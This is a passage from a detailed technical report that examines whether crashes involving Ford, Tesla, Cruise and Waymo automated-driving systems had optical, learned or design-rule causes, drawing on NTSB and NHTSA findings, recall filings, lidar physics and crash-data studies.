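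Emergency braking had no such speed rule, but it needed high confidence from camera and radar combined. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems of this kind to have enough confidence to brake for a stationary car, given the high speed, the darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. The agency agreed that both crashes were probably outside the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems.

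Ford's list mixes three kinds of cause. Darkness is optical, a failure to recognise the rear of a car at night would be learned, and the required confidence is a threshold that engineers set. Images from the Philadelphia car's forward camera survive, but the enlarged ones in the NTSB's report begin two seconds before the crash. The car was then about 65 metres from impact and needed about 78 to stop, so they can't show whether the Elantra was visible in time to stop. In San Antonio, a photograph taken after the crash shows a hazard light lit on the overturned Honda. If it was on beforehand, the Honda was not completely dark.

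The evidence supports, with high confidence, the conclusion that a design rule caused the cruise control to fail in both crashes. The reason emergency braking failed is undetermined. A mixed cause is plausible because either daylight or a better detector might have raised the system's confidence enough for it to brake. In Philadelphia, the driver's speed also mattered. At 45 mph, Ford's cruise-control rule would not have applied, and the NTSB found that the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash.

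The agency concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, and overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. It concluded that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed speeding and Ford's failure to link its speed-limiting function properly to BlueCruise as contributing factors.

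Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with a design rule having caused the crashes, since a rule can work as written and cause a crash without any equipment failing. NHTSA is considering separately whether BlueCruise has a defect. In January 2025 it upgraded its inquiry into the two crashes to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. Shepardson reported that, after the NTSB's decision in 2026, NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

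### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA had been examining the same pattern in Teslas since August 2021, when it opened an evaluation of 11 crashes at sites where emergency crews were working. Most had happened after dark, at scenes with flashing vehicle lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The agency had counted 16 such crashes by June 2022, when it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002.

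In most of the 16 crashes in the 2022 summary, the car issued a collision warning just before impact, and in about half, emergency braking intervened. The sensors had therefore detected the obstacle in those cases, but too late. In the crashes with available video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

When NHTSA closed the analysis in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reported or alleged to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

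A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds, well over the 92 metres a driver needs to stop. The count is therefore strong evidence that the drivers were not watching. It is weaker evidence about the cameras, because people can make out a dark shape when a short-exposure camera records almost nothing. It makes a purely optical cause less likely across the group but does not establish the cause of any single crash.

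NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The recall's software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings, but it was not meant to improve the detection of parked vehicles.

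When NHTSA closed the analysis, it opened a review of whether the recall had worked. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The review was still open in 2025.

### Flashing lights in front of a camera

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), from Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and the Japanese company Fujitsu, tested whether emergency lights were to blame for the number of crashes at emergency scenes. They filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The Honda's blue and red emergency lights were off for the first half and on for the second. The team then ran four publicly available detectors on every frame.

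With the lights off, the detectors reported a car with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence rose and fell, and in three of the detectors it sometimes dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Scattered light from the lamps had changed the colours of the whole car in the image. The effect also appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

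To check that the lights were causing the changes, the team measured one set with a light sensor. The lights had a peak flash frequency of about 1.3 cycles per second, and the detectors' confidence fluctuated at the same rate. Colour and flash pattern also affected confidence. Across seven patterns of blue light, the Faster R-CNN detector still reported the car with confidence above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With blue and red light together, its confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames.

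Feldman and colleagues added three widely used trackers, which can keep following an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it, but none made up for the lost detections. The flash rate could also defeat a rule meant to prevent false braking. If a car brakes only after detecting an obstacle in every frame for a full second, a light that interrupts detection every 0.77 seconds would keep it from ever meeting that condition. At 65 mph, the car would travel 22 metres between interruptions.

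The effect also depended on darkness. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away, ten times at 15-minute intervals as night fell. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in complete darkness. Its confidence stayed high throughout when the lights were off. Many detectors use a threshold of 0.5, so some systems would still have detected the car.

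The failure has an optical trigger, since it disappears in daylight or with the lights off. But a person can still see the car in the image, so a detector with better training should too. The team tested this by combining a flare-removal network with a copy of the detector retrained on night images with added emergency lights. In tests on YouTube videos with two of the detectors, average confidence rose by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33. Existing flare-removal methods had made the images look better without significantly improving detection.

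The failure has both optical and learned causes, because either better light or better software reduces it. The evidence for the learned cause is somewhat weaker because the framework changes the image and the detector at the same time. The test was also not fully independent, since about 1,000 pictures from the same YouTube collection had helped train the flare-removal network.

Nobody has publicly traced a crash to this effect. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors and warn that their results may not match what happened in the documented crashes. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights in certain circumstances. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. The effect occurs mainly in the dark, so it is a poor explanation for the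 Culver City crash, which happened in the morning, and a better one for the night-time crashes in EA22-002. But crews at such scenes also park at odd angles, close lanes and stand still, and each of these can cause a miss without any flashing light. Replaying the same recording with and without the flashes would help to separate these causes.

### Braking for nothing

False braking is the opposite error in the threshold table, and one case has a documented cause. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars that were testing an early version of FSD, after an update made some of them issue false collision warnings or brake for no reason. The company's report to NHTSA attributed this to a communication fault between two computer chips, which made the vision networks work inconsistently and produced wrong speeds for nearby vehicles. The fault was neither optical nor learned, though a driver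 could not have known that from the braking.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22-002, of about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in nine months. Owners described sudden deceleration at highway speed while they were using driver assistance, often several times in one trip. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries when it opened the inquiry. By May 2022, it had received 758 complaints.

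The timing overlapped with Tesla's removal of radar from these models in May 2021, and many owners connected the two. The connection is plausible because a car without radar has to judge from the image alone whether a dark patch is a shadow or an obstacle. But it is not established, since radar can also cause false braking and some 2021 model-year cars still had it.

As with the red lights, owners' complaints aren't enough to tell the causes apart. A log showing a vehicle that wasn't there would suggest a learned cause. If the log showed a real overpass with a score just above the threshold, the choice of threshold would be part of the cause.

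NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026, but as with Williston, the closure does not prove there was no defect. In its letter to Tesla on fog and glare that month, the agency was still asking about false braking.

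## Failures of robotaxis that carry lidar

The Teslas and Fords in the crashes described so far relied at least partly on a camera to recognise what was ahead, so darkness or glare could have contributed to many of those crashes. The robotaxis of Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, and of Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), also carry lidar, which supplies its own light. If darkness and glare were the main cause of perception failures, these cars should avoid most of them. The comparison is imperfect because robotaxis also use detailed maps, keep to chosen cities and have mostly driven at city speeds.

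### How much a recall report reveals

Cruise and Waymo own their cars, so they could usually update the software first and file the recall afterwards. The federal recall form has a field headed "Description of the Cause". On the seven forms discussed below, the companies entered "NR" (not reported) in this field four times and left it blank three times. Readers have to infer the cause from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

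The remedy is often the better guide to the cause, because it shows which part of the system the engineers changed. But a new software release may contain several changes, as did the one Uber used to re-run the Tempe crash, and the companies seldom describe them in detail. Neither company published sensor data with its recalls.

### The bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

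The car hit the rear section of the bus, which was directly ahead and slowing, and Cruise's account gives no indication that the sensors lost track of it. The software gave more weight to its prediction about the hidden front section than to the rear section in view. Better light would not have revealed the front section, and the car didn't need to see it to avoid the crash.

This makes an optical cause very unlikely, but it does not show whether the cause was learned. An engineer could have written the assumption that the rear of a bus follows its front, which is normally true, or a trained model could have learned it from examples. Cruise traced the problem to a software release of 12 January 2023 and replaced that software in all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. It said the failure would not recur but did not describe what it had changed.

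### The pedestrian Cruise's car lost track of

Cruise's most serious crash happened in San Francisco at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

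Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and released a redacted version of its report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's scattered timings into one sequence. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before it hit her. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other.

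The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software dropped its track of her 0.9 seconds later, and from then on it classified and tracked her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph, and Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The stopping formula given earlier supports this, since braking from that speed takes about 5 metres on dry asphalt, which leaves almost a fifth of a second for the system to react. The car sent a braking command only 0.25 seconds before the impact, because it had detected occupied space ahead that it had not identified as a person.

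It was dark, but Exponent's report does not mention environmental conditions as a contributing factor, and the sensors kept registering something where the pedestrian was. The evidence therefore favours a learned cause for the late braking, with moderate confidence. Few training examples would show a person who has just been thrown by another car. The tracker may also have dropped her because of a rule, just as a rule in Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history.

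The dragging had different causes. At the moment of impact, the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of most of the woman's body apart from her legs (Carrier Management, 2024). The collision software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, and it began to do so a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. An error in its map also contributed. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped because a slipping wheel triggered a fault response. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

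The sensors' position, not the light, blocked the lidar's view. The failure still resembles an optical one because the object was missing from the data. There was also a learned cause, since the camera had an image that a better model could have used. The design rule deserves the most weight because it let the car move again after hitting something it had not identified. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

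Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the updated collision software, the car would have remained stationary. The report describes no change to the tracking that had failed two seconds before the impact. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, a range too wide to be very informative about the risk for a fleet of 950 systems.

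Cruise's recall report also describes the woman as lying on the ground in the car's path. Remote staff, who saw a video within seconds, said she had been flung onto the bonnet, and Koopman concluded that she was at least partly on it. If so, she may have been easier for the sensors to detect at first than the report implies.

Cruise also controlled much of the evidence. In January 2024, it filed a review of the crash with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired, conducted the review, which did not cover the safety of the cars. The firm found that Cruise's first two written crash reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, omitted the dragging, and that only the 30-day report mentioned it. Anyone classifying the crash from the early reports would have missed the dragging, which was the subject of the recall.

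### A towed pickup, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion, which implies that the system had detected it.

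The second collision makes a passing reflection or a momentary sensor fault a poor explanation, because two cars with the same faulty software met the same object from the same direction and both failed. The cause was probably learned, because a pickup that travels backwards and doesn't follow the truck towing it is rare in ordinary driving. Waymo did not say whether the prediction came from a trained model, so confidence in this explanation should be moderate. The company updated the software in all 444 affected systems by 12 January 2024 but did not describe the change.

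The next recall, which dealt more explicitly with perception, followed a crash on 21 May 2024, when a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024) reports that the alley's poles stood at street level inside yellow lines. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide.

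1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo did not define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, used to keep the car from swerving for things like plastic bags. If so, the car detected the pole but hit it because the estimated damage was low. A trained model probably produced the score, which would make the cause learned, while the missing road edge and the decision to rely on it are closer to design problems. Waymo changed both the software and the map in 672 systems, so the remedy doesn't show which change would have been enough. The recall report also doesn't explain how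 a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, a question raised in *The Waymo utility pole crash (2024)*, a post on a blog about the safety of autonomous vehicles.

Waymo's cars also hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA listed seven such collisions when it questioned the company in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" (ADS is the automated driving system). Waymo did not say which, so the cause could be a learned error or a design rule. For a thin chain, it could also be optical, for a reason explained below. Waymo wrote that a November 2024 software release had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, a more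 cautious claim than Cruise's that its bus crash would not recur.

### Fixes that did not end the failures

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses began driving past while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it move off.

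Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with this release, although the feature had existed before. The same kind of car with the same sensors had behaved differently before the release, which is strong evidence against an optical cause. The failure combined a prediction error, probably learned, with a design rule that put clearing the way for the bus ahead of waiting for its lights to go off. The November 2025 update reversed that order in 3,067 systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

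The update did not end the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Either the remedy was incomplete or the cars were passing buses because of more than one fault.

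In its 2025 letter opening the first school-bus investigation, NHTSA described a Waymo car that approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right and passed in front of it. American school buses carry their stop arm on the left, so the bus may have hidden the arm from the car. The bus's flashing lights and front crossing arm were also deployed, and whether the cause was optical or learned depends on whether the cameras could see them. Lidar can't settle the question because it doesn't detect whether a red lamp is lit.

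Waymo issued a similar recall for freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first would be a learned cause and the second probably a design rule. Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the signs, which points to a learned cause. But the report gives no time of day, so it doesn't rule out that the signs were hard for the cameras to read.

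The June remedy changed how the cars recognized construction zones and how much priority they gave them, and it slowed the cars when they detected that they might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by November, Waymo was recalling its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One of the two recalls again concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026), a car site's summary of the filings, counts 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States while it worked on a remedy.

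The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed an officer's directions before it temporarily lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies reports that passing traffic blocked the view, and that the junction then looked clear and the car moved forward, hitting a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

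The bus crash and the pedestrian crash show a similar weakness. In all three crashes, the car detected something important and then handled it badly once it was hidden or the tracker lost it. Lidar helps little when an object is hidden, because its light doesn't pass through a bus or a row of cars either. The remedy is software that keeps a reasonable record of what it can no longer detect, which Uber's software in Tempe also lacked.

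### Water on the road

Only one of these recalls concerns the weather. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The perception system had recognised a possible hazard, so the failure was in the response. The most likely cause is a design rule, but confidence is moderate because Waymo didn't explain why the car slowed without stopping, and the system may have had an uncertain estimate of the water's depth.

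As an interim fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 affected systems away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The fix did not change how the cars detected or responded to water, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report. In a statement carried by TTNews, the company also mentioned refining its operations "during periods of intense rain".

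### Where lidar itself fails

None of the recall reports gives the range of a car's lidar in fog, rain or spray, but the physics sets limits that can be calculated. The strength of the echo from a surface is roughly proportional to

ρ × exp(−2 × β × d) / d²

where ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects, β is the fog density from the earlier formula and d is the distance. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. The table applies this to an invented lidar that can just detect a surface reflecting 10% of its light at 100 metres in clear air.

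| Surface | Clear air | Fog, 100 m visibility | Fog, 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, reflects 50% | 224 m | 50 m | 32 m |
| Medium, reflects 10% | 100 m | 35 m | 24 m |
| Very dark, reflects 2% | 45 m | 23 m | 17 m |

The calculation is optimistic, because fog also sends back echoes that can hide a weak echo from a person. Braking from 25 mph takes about 16 metres on wet asphalt, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4. In the thinner fog, this lidar would detect a person in very dark clothes at 23 metres, which leaves the system about 0.6 seconds to react. In the thicker fog, it would detect the same person at 17 metres, which leaves almost no time.

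In daylight fog, a camera can do better than this lidar because light from the scene crosses the fog only once, while a lidar pulse has to cross it twice. A van 50 metres away in the thinner fog keeps about 22% of its contrast, but only 5% of a lidar pulse survives the round trip. Lidar therefore rules out darkness as the explanation for a failure much more thoroughly than it rules out fog.

Spray from a lorry's wheels is patchier than fog. Drops close to the car can return lidar echoes that look like a solid object, and they weaken the echoes from whatever is behind them. Software that discards scattered echoes to avoid braking for spray may also discard a few from real objects, so either the optics or the filtering rule could cause a failure in spray.

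Mirror-like surfaces reflect most of a lidar's light away from the car. If a lidar two metres above the road aims at still water 50 metres ahead, the beam meets the surface at an angle of about two degrees, and roughly three quarters of the light bounces onward. Most of the rest enters the water, and very little returns. A flooded stretch can therefore appear as a gap in the lidar's picture of the road. The gap may alert the software to a problem, but it doesn't show how deep the water is. A polished car door or a glass wall can also leave a gap, and may produce a false echo from an object reflected in it.

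A lidar can miss a thin object that lies between its beams. If its rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 10 centimetres at 30 metres, so a level chain one or two centimetres thick may lie between two rows. The gap narrows to about 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres, but a car at 25 mph needs about 20 metres to stop even on a dry road. A sagging chain will cross some rows, but each beam is usually wider than the chain, so the chain reflects only part of its light. A solid gate is much easier for lidar to detect. An optical cause therefore can't be ruled out for Waymo's collisions with chains, as it more easily could be for a collision with a gate.

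### How far the comparison can be trusted

In most of the failures that Cruise and Waymo describe in their recall reports, the car had already detected the object or hazard but then made an error in tracking, prediction, scoring or decision-making. Neither company attributes a failure to darkness, glare or fog in these reports. This fits the idea that trained models and rules are a harder problem than light.

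But the list of recalls would look much the same even if darkness and glare were a serious problem for cars that rely on cameras alone, because lidar would remove those failures. An investigator can learn from the recalls which failures remain with lidar, but would need crash statistics to estimate how much it prevents, specifically failures per mile in darkness and in daylight for cars with and without lidar.

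Selection also distorts the list. A company is more likely to file a software recall for a fault that software can fix. If fog cuts a lidar's range to 35 metres, no update can restore it, so the practical remedy is to slow down or stay off the road. Waymo chose to stay off flood-prone roads. A fleet that avoids the worst weather will have few crashes in it, and those crashes would show the limits of its sensors most clearly.

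The recalls do not cover every crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation that month without stating a cause, and the NTSB began its own. Because the car carried lidar as well as cameras, investigators should be able to determine when each sensor first detected the child, which those at Williston could not do for the trailer.

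## Counting causes across many crashes

Recalls and investigations can establish, at best, the causes of individual failures. A company deciding whether to spend money on better cameras or on more training data would also want to know what share of all perception failures is optical. Nobody can state that share yet. Estimating it would require a defined population of failures, a complete or random sample of them, enough sensor data to classify each one, and a single rule for classifying them.

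The population of failures is hard to define because most failures never become crashes. A driver who sees fog ahead may take over before the car misses anything, while a driver on a clear day may trust the system until it hits something. Crash counts would then understate the share of failures with optical causes. They could overstate it if drivers see as badly in fog as the cameras do and so correct fewer of the car's mistakes there.

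### Light and weather in the federal data

The main public source is the crash data NHTSA collects under its Standing General Order. Companies must report certain crashes if a driverless or Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and NHTSA publishes most of each report in a monthly spreadsheet.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the form that companies used until June 2025. For lighting, a company chose one value: daylight, dawn or dusk, dark with street lights, dark without them, dark with unknown lighting, other, or unknown. For weather, it could tick several boxes, including clear, cloudy, rain, snow, fog or smoke, and "other", which had room for a short description.

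Neither field had a value for glare, so a crash while driving into a low sun on a dry afternoon could well appear under "daylight" and "clear", just like a crash at noon. Dust had no value of its own either. NHTSA defined "fog or smoke" broadly enough to include it, but one company might choose that value for a dust storm while another chose "other".

NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash, not the day, so an analyst can't calculate the sun's exact position to check for glare. At 40 degrees north, sunset moves about 45 minutes earlier during October, so the sun's height at a given time in the late afternoon varies by about eight degrees over the month. That can determine whether the sun is in the camera's view or above it. Glare also depends on the car's direction, and NHTSA may withhold the exact location as personal information.

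NHTSA defines the crash time field as local time, but Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla's reports give it in UTC, the international reference time. Arizona is seven hours behind UTC, so a 3 a.m. crash there is listed as 10:00, and anyone who read that as local time would mistake a night crash for a daytime one.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Companies must report even unverified information and don't have to investigate further. They also don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so researchers cannot use the data to calculate a crash rate for any lighting condition.

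### What companies withhold, and what changed in 2025

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. In the narrative, companies must bracket the specific words they consider confidential, and NHTSA asks them to keep such claims narrow.

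In practice, Tesla's confidentiality claims are broad. Lambert, who writes for Electrek, calculates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and that it has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) supported continuing the programme but objected to these redactions, because narratives can help researchers understand how a crash happened. The redactions severely limit any count of optical causes, since the narrative is the natural place to mention glare. A federal judge has found Tesla's narratives confidential, as described earlier, so they are unlikely to be published soon.

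The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June, makes it harder to compare crashes before and after that date. Until then, a Level 2 crash was reportable if a vehicle had to be towed away. Now the crash must involve a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor driverless-car crashes in which damage probably doesn't exceed $1,000. If crashes in the dark tend to be more severe than crashes by day, removing the milder ones would raise the share of reported crashes that happened in the dark, even if the cars performed the same.

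Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information, which reduces double counting. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. The agency also reduced the number of fields and now requires updates only on certain topics, including injuries, damage and the narrative, but not lighting or weather. If a company later discovers that the sun was shining into the camera, it would therefore mainly have to correct the narrative, which it may withhold.

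NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting during "portions of the defined time-period", so some months may be affected more than others. A rise in reported crashes in fog could therefore reflect better record-keeping. Tesla's remote data probably increase its count relative to other makers, while its labelling problems reduce it, and the size of neither effect is public.

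### Fatal crashes behind the redactions

Lambert has tried to recover some of the missing information by matching Tesla's reports to news stories. He converts the reported time to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks the city, the vehicle and whether the crash was fatal. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches from a continuing investigation.

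Two of the matched crashes show that a match may reveal little about the cause. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* reports that one Tesla stopped on a Florida motorway at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, and another stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, at 3 a.m. on 31 October. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. The Florida report lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero.

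The cars may have braked for something that was not there, which could be a learned error. Or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep, and the system may have stopped the cars as designed. Because Tesla withheld the narrative and the software version, the reports don't show whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD. Both crashes happened at night, so a count based on the lighting field would add both to the total for darkness, although nothing public suggests that darkness caused either.

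TechRadar also reports that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its Level 2 crashes.

### The study of dawn and dusk

The most prominent statistical result on light comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Nature Communications, 2024). It found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for driverless cars as for human-driven ones (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79).

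The researchers collected records of 2,100 automated-vehicle crashes, 1,099 with driverless systems and 1,001 with Level 2 systems, and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven cars. For the main analysis, they used 548 driverless-system crashes in California. They matched each one to five human-driven crashes on the same kind of road, at the same place or within five miles, and controlled for day of the week and time of day. They then used a regression model to estimate which features distinguished the driverless crashes from their matches.

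Matching on place and time is a sensible way to keep busy junctions and rush hours from distorting the comparison. But the study compares crashes with other crashes, not with trips that ended safely. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that the difference in exposure between the two groups is too great for a direct comparison of crash risk. Their odds ratio is

odds ratio = (A₁ / A₀) / (H₁ / H₀)

where A₁ and A₀ are the driverless crashes at dawn or dusk and at other times, and H₁ and H₀ are the human-driven ones. Each count is a crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars covered 8% of their miles at dawn or dusk and human drivers 4%. The odds ratio would then be about 2.1 even if dusk made neither group more likely to crash. Matching on the time of day should remove much of this effect, though perhaps not all of it.

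The matching also limits the evidence about dusk. Each driverless crash and its five human-driven matches happened at similar hours, so the light should usually have been alike, and the model's estimate for dusk depends only on groups in which the light differed. The recorded light can differ because of the season, since 6 p.m. is dark in December and bright in June, or because of how the crashes were labeled. The human-driven crashes came from a police database, while companies described their own, and an officer and an employee may disagree about when dusk begins.

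In the raw figures, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of all the automated-vehicle crashes and 4.9% of the human-driven ones, an odds ratio of about 0.7, which is in the opposite direction from the adjusted result. The raw figures don't refute that result, because they include Level 2 cars and don't adjust for place or time, and a separate model of the full data also found higher odds at dawn and dusk. However, if the 3.5% also held for the 548 driverless crashes, only about 19 of them happened at dawn or dusk, so labelling a few crashes differently could change the estimate substantially, as the wide interval suggests.

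The model also adjusts for injury severity, which is a result of the crash, and this can distort its estimates for causes. For example, if police records leave out many minor crashes that companies must report, severity partly reflects who reported the crash.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may not adapt quickly to changing light, that shadows and reflections may interfere with them, and that recognition software may become less accurate. They also suggest that the cars may lack situational awareness and driving experience. A camera adapting too slowly would be an optical cause, while a lack of experience sounds more like a learned one. The study tests neither explanation because the crash records contain no images or detector output.

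Rain complicates the optical explanation. It degrades camera images and lidar, yet driverless cars had about a third of the odds of a crash in rain that human-driven cars had, which the paper partly attributes to radar. Another possible explanation is that companies keep their cars off the road in heavy rain, which is easier to avoid than dusk.

*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) studies crash severity using Californian reports and emergency braking using data from driverless taxis in China. It lists "adverse environments" among the risk factors. That is compatible with the dusk result but doesn't confirm it, since a factor can make crashes more severe without making them more frequent.

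### Why poor light does not establish an optical cause

Even if better data confirmed that driverless cars crash far more often at dusk, the cause could still be learned rather than optical. Dawn and dusk are short, so a training set collected on ordinary drives contains few such images unless engineers add more. A detector may then miss a pedestrian even when the image contains enough information to detect them. An engineer may also have set the braking threshold using daylight scores, which tend to be higher, so that it discards correct detections at dusk.

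Human drivers also see less well at dusk, and their mistakes add to the count of crashes involving driverless cars. In the data that Abdel-Aty and Ding collected, human-driven cars hit cars with driverless systems from behind 252 times, while the reverse happened 67 times. In 72% of those 67 crashes, a person was driving the car with the driverless system. A driverless car's crash at dusk is therefore not necessarily a failure of its perception, or even of its software.

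Good light doesn't rule out an optical cause either, since a flickering traffic light can look unlit to a camera at noon.

### Twenty crashes under two rules

A constructed example shows how much the count for each cause depends on the counting rule. Of twenty crashes, eight happened in poor light (night, dusk, fog or glare). Investigators ran replay tests on every crash whose sensor data survived and got these results.

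| Result | Poor light | Good light |
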